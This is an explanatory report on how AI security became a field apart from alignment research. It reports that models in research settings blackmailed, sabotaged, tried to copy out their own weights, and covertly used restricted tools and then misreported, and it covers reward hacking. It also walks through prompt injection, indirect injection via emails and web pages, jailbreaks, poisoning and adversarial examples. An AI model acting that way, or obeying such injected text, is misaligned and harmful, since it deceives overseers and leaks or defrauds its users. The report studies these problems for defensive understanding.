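# The rise of AI security as a profession separate from alignment research

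## What AI security and alignment research are, and what makes an occupation a profession

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, their data and whatever they connect to from deliberate attack. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Both fields deal with systems that behave in ways the people in charge of them didn't want, and many people use "safety" and "security" for either. But the fields have separate histories. Alignment research developed with different funders, training and vocabulary, and AI security has recently acquired its own products, exams, job titles and ranked lists of risks.

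An email assistant can illustrate the difference between AI security and alignment research. Suppose a company connects a language model to its employees' mailboxes and lets it read, summarise and send mail unprompted. This makes it an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools. Suppose the assistant then forwards a private exchange about an employee's sick leave to an address outside the company. An outsider may have caused this by sending the employee an ordinary-looking email which mentioned in passing that the personnel department had already agreed to share the file with her, and the model acted on that sentence. This is a prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The same leak could also happen without an attacker. The company may have told the assistant to answer clients' questions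 as fully as the mail allowed, and when a client asked why his project was late, the true answer was in the sick-leave exchange.

Researchers have staged a similar attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of whether an email assistant will send mail its user never authorised. One model writes professional emails that never give a direct command but include a clause claiming that permission already exists. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents that had working email accounts and file systems, under both friendly and hostile conditions. The eleven cases they wrote up include agents that disclosed sensitive information and agents that obeyed people who did not own them. The study was exploratory, so it shows that agents do these things but not how often.

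A security engineer will approach the attack by first writing a threat model, which states what to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can do. Here the engineer must protect the mailbox from anyone who can email the employee. Such an adversary can write anything in the email but cannot log in. The client's question can't have a threat model because it involves no adversary. That case is an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what was intended. The company asked for full answers but meant full answers within the bounds of discretion. The employee suffers the same harm in both cases. AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone attacks them, and alignment research is one part of it.

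### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide what they protect into three properties, taken from older work on information systems. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies all three to AI.

Confidentiality means that restricted information does not reach people without permission to see it. In 2024 a researcher showed that a prompt injection could make Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce a link that sent the chat history to an attacker's server when the user clicked it. Integrity means that unauthorised manipulation has not changed a system's data or impaired how it works. Someone who alters a small share of a model's training data can plant a hidden behaviour in the finished model, which is a loss of integrity even if the behaviour never appears. Availability means that authorised users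 can get the service when they need it. Attackers can reduce it with "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible.

The email attack first compromises integrity, when the model starts following the outsider's instructions, and then confidentiality. Companies adapt the list of security properties to their own preferences. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds accountability to the usual three (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and treats it as an essential part of AI security.

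### Two ways of drawing the line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by whether harm is intentional. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. In this account, a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who means harm, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

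Accidents and attacks can corrupt the same message, but they call for different tools. If Alice sends Bob a message over a line where noise may garble it, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can repeat the computation to see whether the results match. This doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because the eavesdropper can compute a new checksum for the altered version. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

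The test sorts many cases quickly. A chatbot has a safety problem if gaps in its training data lead it to give wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it, and a security problem if an attacker can manipulate it into writing malicious code. Industry makes roughly the same distinction. In NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), safety covers undesirable behaviour such as bias and invented facts, and security covers adversarial threats and misuse. Lin and colleagues add that each kind of failure can cause the other. A hijacked car can crash, propagandists can exploit a known bias, and fixing one weakness can create another.

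Qi and colleagues compare safety and security on four counts, without treating any one as the sole test. They first compare what each protects. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. They then compare threat models. Security assumes an adversary, whereas safety research has mostly studied accidents, although that has been changing.

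The two fields also frame their problems differently. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so engineers with enough data can estimate those rates and reduce the average. Attackers adapt, and one who can trigger a fault deliberately may cause it every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million uses. Security researchers therefore plan for the worst case (a "min-max" problem, in mathematical terms). They largely write off a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it, even though it may still prevent accidents among ordinary users.

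The last difference between safety and security is in governance and liability. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity. American courts might hold a company liable for harm if it released a model with no safeguards, but if the company had followed best practice and a user got past the safeguards, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so two governments could sign an agreement on "AI safety" with different scopes in mind.

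The intent test is easier to apply than the comparison on four counts, but it explains less, as the dispute over jailbreaks shows. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Critics of jailbreak research object that the bomb-making instructions it extracts are naive and impractical, so no one is in more danger than before. Qi and colleagues reply that the refusal is itself worth protecting, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the text is worthless. The intent test classifies jailbreaks as a security problem, but it does not explain why two competent people disagree about whether the failure matters when one looks at harm in the world and the other at the state of the system. Intent can also be hard to determine, because some people provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

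Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, distinguishes safety from security much as Qi and colleagues do, but denies that alignment is a subset of safety. She argues that in engineering, what people want from a system is a requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm a system may do even while it meets its requirements. For example, it is a requirement that a self-driving car get into the proper lane before a turn, and a safety requirement that it not cross the lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit.

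Khlaaf's point also applies to the mailbox example. A company that wanted to spy on its employees could have an assistant that was perfectly aligned with its wishes but harmful to everyone who wrote an email. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues nevertheless list alignment under safety, and this report does the same. But Khlaaf is still right that aligning a system with its operator's intent does not make it safe for other people.

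### When the model itself acts against its operator

The intent test is least useful for a model that works against the people who run it. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives among unintended causes, and the adversaries they name are hackers, criminal organisations, state agents and malicious insiders, so this case counts as a safety problem. But "accident" poorly describes a model that covertly gains access to a restricted tool and then misreports what it did.

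Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government treat misaligned models as it treats untrustworthy staff. The memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour. They report that models in research settings have committed blackmail and sabotage and tried to copy out their own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They concede that models may not behave the same way in deployment as in a contrived test. Their conclusion that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the one human employees pose goes further than that evidence.

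As Pistillo and colleagues read the official definitions, an insider risk requires only authorised access and an action that does damage. The US National Insider Threat Task Force wrote in 2012 of insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and the federal cybersecurity agency's definition covers carelessness and mistakes. Part of security practice therefore did not require intent long before anyone worried about language models. Most of these definitions do assume that the insider is a person. Pistillo and colleagues want to close this gap with adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and procedures for withdrawing a model's access.

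*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) presents a threat model for the same case, which it calls "agentic insider threat". It lists the attacker's position as "none", because the threat arises from training, and the attacker's knowledge as "not applicable". The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only afterwards. It is not evidence about how well tests work on actual models.

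The four counts of Qi and colleagues fit the case better because they allow more than one answer. When a model copies out its own weights, it takes an asset whose confidentiality security staff already guard. What the copy then does in the world is a question of safety. The assumption of an opponent who adapts may also fit, though no human is attacking. Why the model acted this way is a question for alignment researchers.

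### Three uses of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" has three meanings. The first is securing AI systems, such as an email assistant, against people who would manipulate them. The second is using AI to attack or defend other systems. For example, the US National Security Agency uses models on limited release to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, according to press reports that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The third is protecting the laboratories that build the most capable models, chiefly to prevent a foreign state or criminal group from stealing the model weights.

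These uses partly overlap, since stealing a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality under any definition. But securing a laboratory's servers does not protect a hospital whose chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a patient's letter, and the two jobs require different expertise. From here on, "AI security" means securing AI systems unless otherwise noted.

### What makes an occupation a profession

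Sociologists have two well-known yardsticks for judging whether an occupation has become a profession. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence: people first do the work full time, then a training school opens, and then practitioners found an association, campaign for legal protection through licensing, and adopt a formal code of ethics. Newer occupations often depart from this order, which Wilensky attributed to the struggles for power and status found in every line of work.

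He did not think completing the steps was enough. People were already calling any occupation "professionalized" once it had specialists or certificates, but he thought two older criteria mattered more: expertise that practitioners exercise on their own authority, and an ideal of service. He concluded that very few occupations would ever have the standing of medicine or law.

In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) regretted that readers of his earlier article had overlooked what he thought was its most original theme, the kind of knowledge a profession needs. Laymen already know what is too general, and knowledge that is too specific is "easily programmed". A strong claim to professional status rests on knowledge between these extremes, learned partly from books and partly from supervised practice. This test is awkward for AI security, because if a scanner can run the standard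 attacks on a chatbot, the expertise has to lie in what the scanner misses. Wilensky also recalled, with some astonishment, how many leaders of professional associations had written to ask him how to achieve professional status, requests he resisted.

Andrew Abbott's standard for a profession applies where occupations compete for work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction", which amounts to an accepted claim to a set of problems. Two years earlier, in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a study of American and English lawyers, he had argued that competition over work is the determining fact in the history of professions. A profession makes its claim to the public, the legal system and employers, and any of them may accept it while the others do not. Professions compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine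 a problem as their own. Where psychology borders on medicine, for instance, which profession handles a complaint depends a good deal on whether people regard it as mental or physical.

Jurisdiction is a better measure than Wilensky's steps of whether AI security has become separate from alignment research or has merely grown, because an occupation can complete the steps without challenging another occupation, but it always holds jurisdiction against a rival. For example, people who call a misbehaving model an insider treat it as a problem for a security department, with its monitoring and access rules, while those who call it misaligned treat it as a problem for researchers who study training. Apollo Research, which studies misalignment, used the term "insider" when it wrote to the US government.

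## Two research traditions with different aims, to 2022

Before chatbots, the two fields had little to compete over. Security researchers studied spam filters, virus detectors and image classifiers that people were already trying to fool or might soon try to, while the people who became alignment researchers mostly worried about machines that nobody had built yet. The two groups also explained the failures of learning systems differently, and two short formulas show much of the difference.

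### Spam filters and the first attacks on learning systems

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, developed around spam filtering. In the early 2000s, many spam filters used a method called naive Bayes. Such a filter learns from old emails how much more often each word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, converts that ratio into a score, and adds up the scores for all the words in a new message. If the total passes a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) how spammers evaded these filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Enough innocent words will bring the total below the threshold while leaving the advertisement in the email.

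Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth, since too much editing would stop the email from selling anything. The filter's designer then works out what such a spammer would send and adjusts the filter to catch it. In tests on spam, the adjusted filter greatly outperformed a standard one. The model assumes that both players know each other's costs and how the filter works, which Dalvi and colleagues conceded was unlikely in practice. But they had identified a problem that existing methods missed. Engineers could already handle data that drift over time but had no systematic way to handle data that change because of the filter itself.

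Spammers and filter makers kept adapting to each other for years. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, so filter makers added software that reads text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) told this history partly to correct the many neural network papers that implied adversarial machine learning had started in 2014. They traced it to 2004 and complained that newcomers were rediscovering things security researchers had known for years. The field held a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007, and its own annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

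*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defined the field and classified attacks by whether the attacker can alter the training data or only send inputs to a finished system, whether the attack has one target or many, and what kind of security it violates. An attack on a filter can violate integrity by getting harmful items passed as normal, availability by making the filter block so many harmless items that it becomes useless, or privacy by using the filter's responses to extract private information.

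Their attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter, was an example of the second kind. The attacker sends the victim emails that contain an entire dictionary. The filter trains on them as spam, so it treats every word in the dictionary as more suspicious and starts to filter out ordinary mail. A victim who keeps losing real messages may switch the filter off, and will then see the advertisements it was blocking. The attack worked even when its emails made up only a small percentage of the training set. Huang and colleagues also described a slower attack on software that detects unusual network traffic. If the attacker adds a little more junk traffic each week, the detector learns to treat it as normal. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% a week took far longer to have this effect but was harder to notice.

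### Adversarial examples and why small changes add up

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found a similar weakness in deep neural networks, the layered models that had begun to excel at recognising images and speech. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) they showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel an image. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". An image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different number of layers or different training data, so an attacker might not need a copy of the target. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits the 2013 paper with first observing the phenomenon. That credit is fair for neural networks, though spammers had fooled simpler classifiers a decade earlier.

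*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the cause was simple addition. A linear classifier multiplies each input, such as a pixel in an image, by a learned weight and sums the results to get a score, much as the spam filter summed its words. If an attacker shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the score. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

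With 1,000 inputs, weights that average 0.5 in size, and shifts of 0.01, each input contributes 0.005 on average and the score moves by 5. That would flip the label of an image whose score was 3 above the threshold. With 10,000 inputs, the score would move by 50, even though each pixel still shifted by only 0.01.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.5 in size and the 1,000 shifts have random signs, the score typically moves by only about 0.16. A classifier can therefore do well in tests with noisy images and still fail completely against someone who knows its weights.

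Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make deep networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. To test the idea, they calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel one step that way. They called this the fast gradient sign method. A simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network that had to recognise all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were a quarter of the full brightness range and easy to see, but people could still read the digits.

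The attack has held up better than the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the theory assumes. The sum above is still correct for linear classifiers, but it is at best a partial explanation for deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence, now known as adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images as well as clean ones. This cut the deeper network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise left the error rate at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network's average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%. The test used only the one-step attack.

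### Average loss and worst-case loss

Adversarial training changes what the training is for. Let θ stand for a model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss, written E, as small as possible:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

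minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than ε. The attacker picks the δ that most increases the model's loss on each input, and the trainer picks the weights that keep this loss low.

The first formula assumes that the inputs a model meets in use will come from the same source as its training data, and that this source does not change in response to the model. The second assumes that somebody who knows the model will look at each input and choose the worst available change. Qi and colleagues draw this contrast between accidents and attacks. The second formula still averages over ordinary starting points, however, and it assumes that the attacker stays within S. S is in effect a threat model in mathematical form, and the formula gives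 no guarantee against an attacker who does anything else.

Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks this way required much larger networks than classifying clean images did, and the protection was still incomplete. Their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, but the figure for CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was 46%. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated too much on tiny changes. Malware writers have no reason to make their software nearly identical to a harmless program, and someone who wants to get a film past a copyright detector can simply rotate the picture.

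### Alignment research starts from a wrong objective

Both formulas are based on the assumption that the loss, L, measures what people care about and that the difficulty lies in the inputs. Alignment researchers start by suspecting that L itself is wrong.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early case that a machine's badly chosen goal could lead to catastrophe without any attacker. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. His argument concerned future machines, so a security engineer of the time would have found little in it to test.

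In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the system produces harmful results that nobody expected. They thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and wanted to discuss practical problems instead. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens, or clean the office with harsh chemicals that had worked in a factory.

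The chemicals are an example of "distributional shift", where the inputs in use differ from those in training. This breaks the assumption behind average loss even without an attacker. Amodei and colleagues called the disabled vision "reward hacking". The robot does exactly what its formula rewards, so restricting the inputs would not help.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, focuses on five problems and mentions security only in one line near the end, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness and abuse. Amodei and colleagues asked there what a malicious adversary could do to a machine-learning system. They called research on such topics urgent and expected it to overlap with their own.

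AI safety itself contained more than one community. Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) described two groups that used the name. Safety engineers set requirements for systems such as flight aids and gathered evidence that the systems met them. The other group looked further ahead and studied the goals of machines more capable than people. Ward, who had worked on the assurance of autonomous systems and was moving into research on human values, wanted each group to learn from the other. He did not include security researchers as a third group, although he mentioned "robustness" as one of the problems in a scheme from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

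*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* drew the boundary much more widely. Hendrycks and colleagues made alignment one of four parts of safety, alongside robustness, monitoring and what they called systemic safety. They put resistance to attackers under robustness and cyberattacks under systemic safety. Monitoring included the search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition lock with a backdoor might work perfectly for years and then open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the paper's four authors, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the wider boundary did not come from a rival group.

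Hendrycks and colleagues also had a technical reason to bring the subjects together. Developers often cannot write down what they want, so they train one network to estimate it and a second system to score well on that estimate. The second system will tend to find any errors in the estimate, much as an attacker finds errors in a classifier. In a boat-racing game, for instance, a system got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The estimate therefore has to withstand a persistent search for its mistakes, which is the problem in the second formula, with the trained system in the attacker's place. This is a good argument for alignment researchers to learn from security, but the problems still differ because an estimate can be hard to exploit and still leave out something people value.

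### Red teaming and research money

By 2018 some researchers from both traditions were asking who should do the attacking. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a 2017 workshop at Oxford with experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included Amodei, Steinhardt and two employees of the security firm Endgame. They called AI safety an "adjacent" field because it dealt with unintended harm, while they were concerned with people who use AI to do harm or who attack AI systems.

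They recommended that AI developers make extensive use of red teaming, in which security experts or members of an organisation deliberately attack its systems and practices to find weaknesses. They wanted these exercises to look for safety problems as well as security holes. In an appendix, they left open who should be responsible for red teaming and what would give them an incentive to do it. They also asked whether it could find most of the serious flaws or whether AI systems offered too many places to attack, and how far the skills needed to undermine an AI system overlap with those needed to build one. If the overlap is large, developers can do the work themselves and there is less need for a separate occupation. There was little experience to draw on at that point, because researchers had published many theoretical attacks but had only just begun systematically testing AI systems in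 actual use.

Research funders sometimes kept the subjects apart. Qi and colleagues give two American examples. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, paid for defences against attacks on AI through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. In 2023, the National Science Foundation excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" from its call for research on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Two programmes do not show how money was divided across the field, and a funder may exclude a subject because another programme covers it. Researchers saw the divide too. A 2021 workshop on security and safety at the machine-learning conference ICLR noted that the two communities had different perspectives and called for them to work together.

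### Little practice outside the laboratory

Microsoft was early to assign its own staff to work on attacks against AI, setting up an AI red team in 2018. In 2020 it published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with other organisations, including MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks. MITRE expanded the matrix in 2021 and renamed it ATLAS, for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

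ATLAS groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from hostile users. Academic taxonomies, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, sorted attacks by their effect on a learning algorithm. ATLAS presented attacks in a format that corporate security teams already used, which made it easier for those teams to treat attacks on models as part of their job.

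Few companies were ready to secure their machine-learning systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. Most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, according to the summary in Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found that they prioritised making their systems work and had little awareness of security and privacy threats.

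Later studies found much the same. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Lukas Bieringer and colleagues reported on people at small companies that used machine learning. Some thought attacks on models were important, while others had not heard of them or were not concerned. Many could not clearly distinguish these attacks from ordinary computer security problems. Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), whose title quotes one of them. A main obstacle was that practitioners had hardly come across the attacks or the tools for dealing with them. These samples are too small to show what share of companies had a problem, but across the studies, people who built learning systems seldom regarded attacks on them as part of their job.

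Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with an education in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models (p = 0.017), while an education in machine learning made no significant difference (p = 0.101). The p-values for work experience were much closer, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result for education fits what interviewees in the larger studies described.

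## Chatbots give both groups the same attacks to study, 2022 to 2023

Most attacks on neural networks had required programming and some mathematics. In September 2022 it became clear that anyone who could write an English sentence could attack software built on a language model. Security engineers and people who worried about alignment were soon studying the same failures and drawing different conclusions from them.

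### Instructions and data in a single text

A language model predicts how a text continues. In 2022 companies were building products on GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. They wrote an instruction, such as to translate the text below into French, added the customer's text, and sent both to the model as a single text. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples in which the customer's text included a command to ignore the instruction above it and write a taunt instead. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

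The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He argued that it was a security hole, not just an amusing trick, because people were already building software this way. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

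Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name they type into a database command. An attacker can type a name followed by a quotation mark and a second command. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs what follows, which might delete the whole customer table. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and sending the name separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the name, so nothing in the name can change what the command does.

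Willison wanted the same arrangement for language models, with separate channels for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with two fields, but text in the data field could still override the instructions. By April 2023 he thought real separation was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with existing designs. A model computes each new word from all the text it has received. Developers can mark the operator's text and train the model to prioritize it, but that priority is only a tendency learned from examples, and no separate program enforces it.

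Other fixes failed quickly. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks, in a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that. Some people proposed using a second model to check for attacks. Marco Buono then wrote an attack that included a message to the checking model, which reported no attack. Companies now sell similar filters.

Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that a filter that stopped 99% of attacks would not satisfy him, because someone would eventually find an attack that got through. Security researchers had long applied the same worst-case reasoning to classifiers. Willison also noted that a developer who switched to a newer model would have to start testing again, since it might respond differently to the same text. A software engineer known as Glyph gave a deeper reason for pessimism.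 He argued that SQL injection exploits a mistake in syntax, which a programmer can correct, but English instructions to a model have no formal syntax, so there is no equivalent mistake to fix.

### An email summariser reads a hostile message

In these first cases, the attacker used the service directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that a model connected to the web or to a mailbox also takes in text from people who have no access to the model. They called an attack through such text "indirect prompt injection".

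Suppose an accounts clerk uses an email summariser. Each morning the software combines its operator's instruction to summarise the new messages with the text of twenty emails and sends it all to a model. One email, from a stranger, includes a line asking any software that reads it to say in the summary that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. The model now has two instructions about the summary and may follow both. If it does, the clerk, who reads the summary instead of the emails, pays the next invoice into the stranger's account.

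The clerk's employer loses the money, the supplier goes unpaid, and the clerk probably gets the blame, though none of them did anything hostile. The attacker never logged in to the system, and the company that trained the model may never hear of the theft.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could appear in a browser sidebar and answer questions about the page the user was viewing. The researchers found that instructions on the page could steer it even when the user couldn't see them. They also described how an email assistant that can read and send mail might spread an attack like a computer worm, by forwarding the hostile message to people whose assistants would do the same.

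Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model read untrusted text to running an untrusted program. The comparison mattered to security engineers, who had decades of experience with such programs. The paper used it to list harms they would recognise, including data theft, fraud and loss of service. It also noted that an attacker needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model, which could make these attacks more attractive to criminals than earlier attacks on machine learning systems. The paper's demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed.

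### Jailbreaks and the people who made them

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary, and the target is the rules the developer trained the model to follow. A student who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a drug wanted that answer and is not its victim, though someone else may be. The clerk's employer can reduce the danger by having someone confirm every change of bank details, but this sort of check does nothing about a jailbreak, because the user wanted the text itself.

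People did not use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" consistently. Greshake and colleagues counted getting round a chatbot's content restrictions as prompt injection. A large public contest in 2023 also used "prompt injection" for a challenge to get a harmful reply out of a model, which fits the definition of a jailbreak.

Jailbreaking became a popular pastime after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were jailbreaking, held that December and January. The researchers began with those most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), artists, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked at Microsoft,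 Google or Scale AI. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to take part.

Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. A few had professional reasons, and one hoped somebody would hire him to do it. They had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection and two jailbreaking, while others preferred alchemy or spellcasting.

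Inie and colleagues chose the term "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and defined the activity by five features. Its practitioners look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand, build on one another's discoveries, and have what the researchers called an alchemist's mindset, trying things without knowing why they work. The finding that they mean no harm partly reflects who was interviewed. People who publish their attacks under their own names are unlikely to be criminals, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody would have confessed to a crime in an interview.

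Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. One professional described arriving with an academic framework for attacking models, then starting over and doing what people on Twitter were doing. In Wilensky's terms, this was far from the knowledge of an established profession, since it had few textbooks and no supervised training. But the work was also hard to automate. Inie and colleagues thought much of the craft was tacit and would be lost if testers relied only on software.

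### One result, two readings

OpenAI and other developers had trained their chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers hoped that such methods would teach models to behave as people intended. If a user could get a forbidden answer by asking for it as part of a story, the training had apparently taught the model to refuse requests worded in certain ways, but not to withhold that help in general.

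One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed took roughly this view. He didn't much care whether a chatbot said racist things, but he wanted to know whether developers who tried to stop an AI from doing something could succeed. He worried that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would keep building more powerful systems, believing he knew how to control them. He wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

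Another interviewee thought like a security engineer. Someone had shown him a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. He explained how prompt injection worked, they tried it, and the site produced pictures of beheadings. He concluded that developers shouldn't build some applications until someone found a fix. He was concerned that the product relied on a protection that didn't work, and said little about what the model had or hadn't learned.

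Both readings are reasonable, but a jailbreak is weaker evidence about training than it may appear. Qi and colleagues point out that alignment training reduces accidental harm to ordinary users even though attackers can get round it, and they recommend judging it separately on accidental harm and on resistance to attack. A chatbot that almost never gives dangerous advice unprompted has learned something its developer intended. The jailbreak shows that this behaviour depends on circumstances the developer didn't choose, which is worrying in a system that may later act with little supervision.

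A third interviewee had noticed a cultural divide over whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots", and thought the divide was silly because nobody knew how to prevent either.

### Whether harmless jailbreaks matter

Sceptics thought the jailbreaks of this period harmless, and the security reply was that a broken refusal is a failure whatever its consequences. This reply looks weak by itself, because few people would pay to prevent a harmless failure. Qi and colleagues accept that the hazards from jailbroken models were moderate in 2024, but expect them to grow as models become more capable. They argue that studying refusals before a harmful case occurs will better prepare researchers to control those later models. Cem Anil, who worked on alignment at Anthropic, made much the same case that year in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they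 found*. He said that models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but that this might change, and that developers should stress-test their techniques before failures became more serious. The security and alignment arguments therefore led to the same programme of work, and both depend on lessons from weaker models carrying over to stronger ones.

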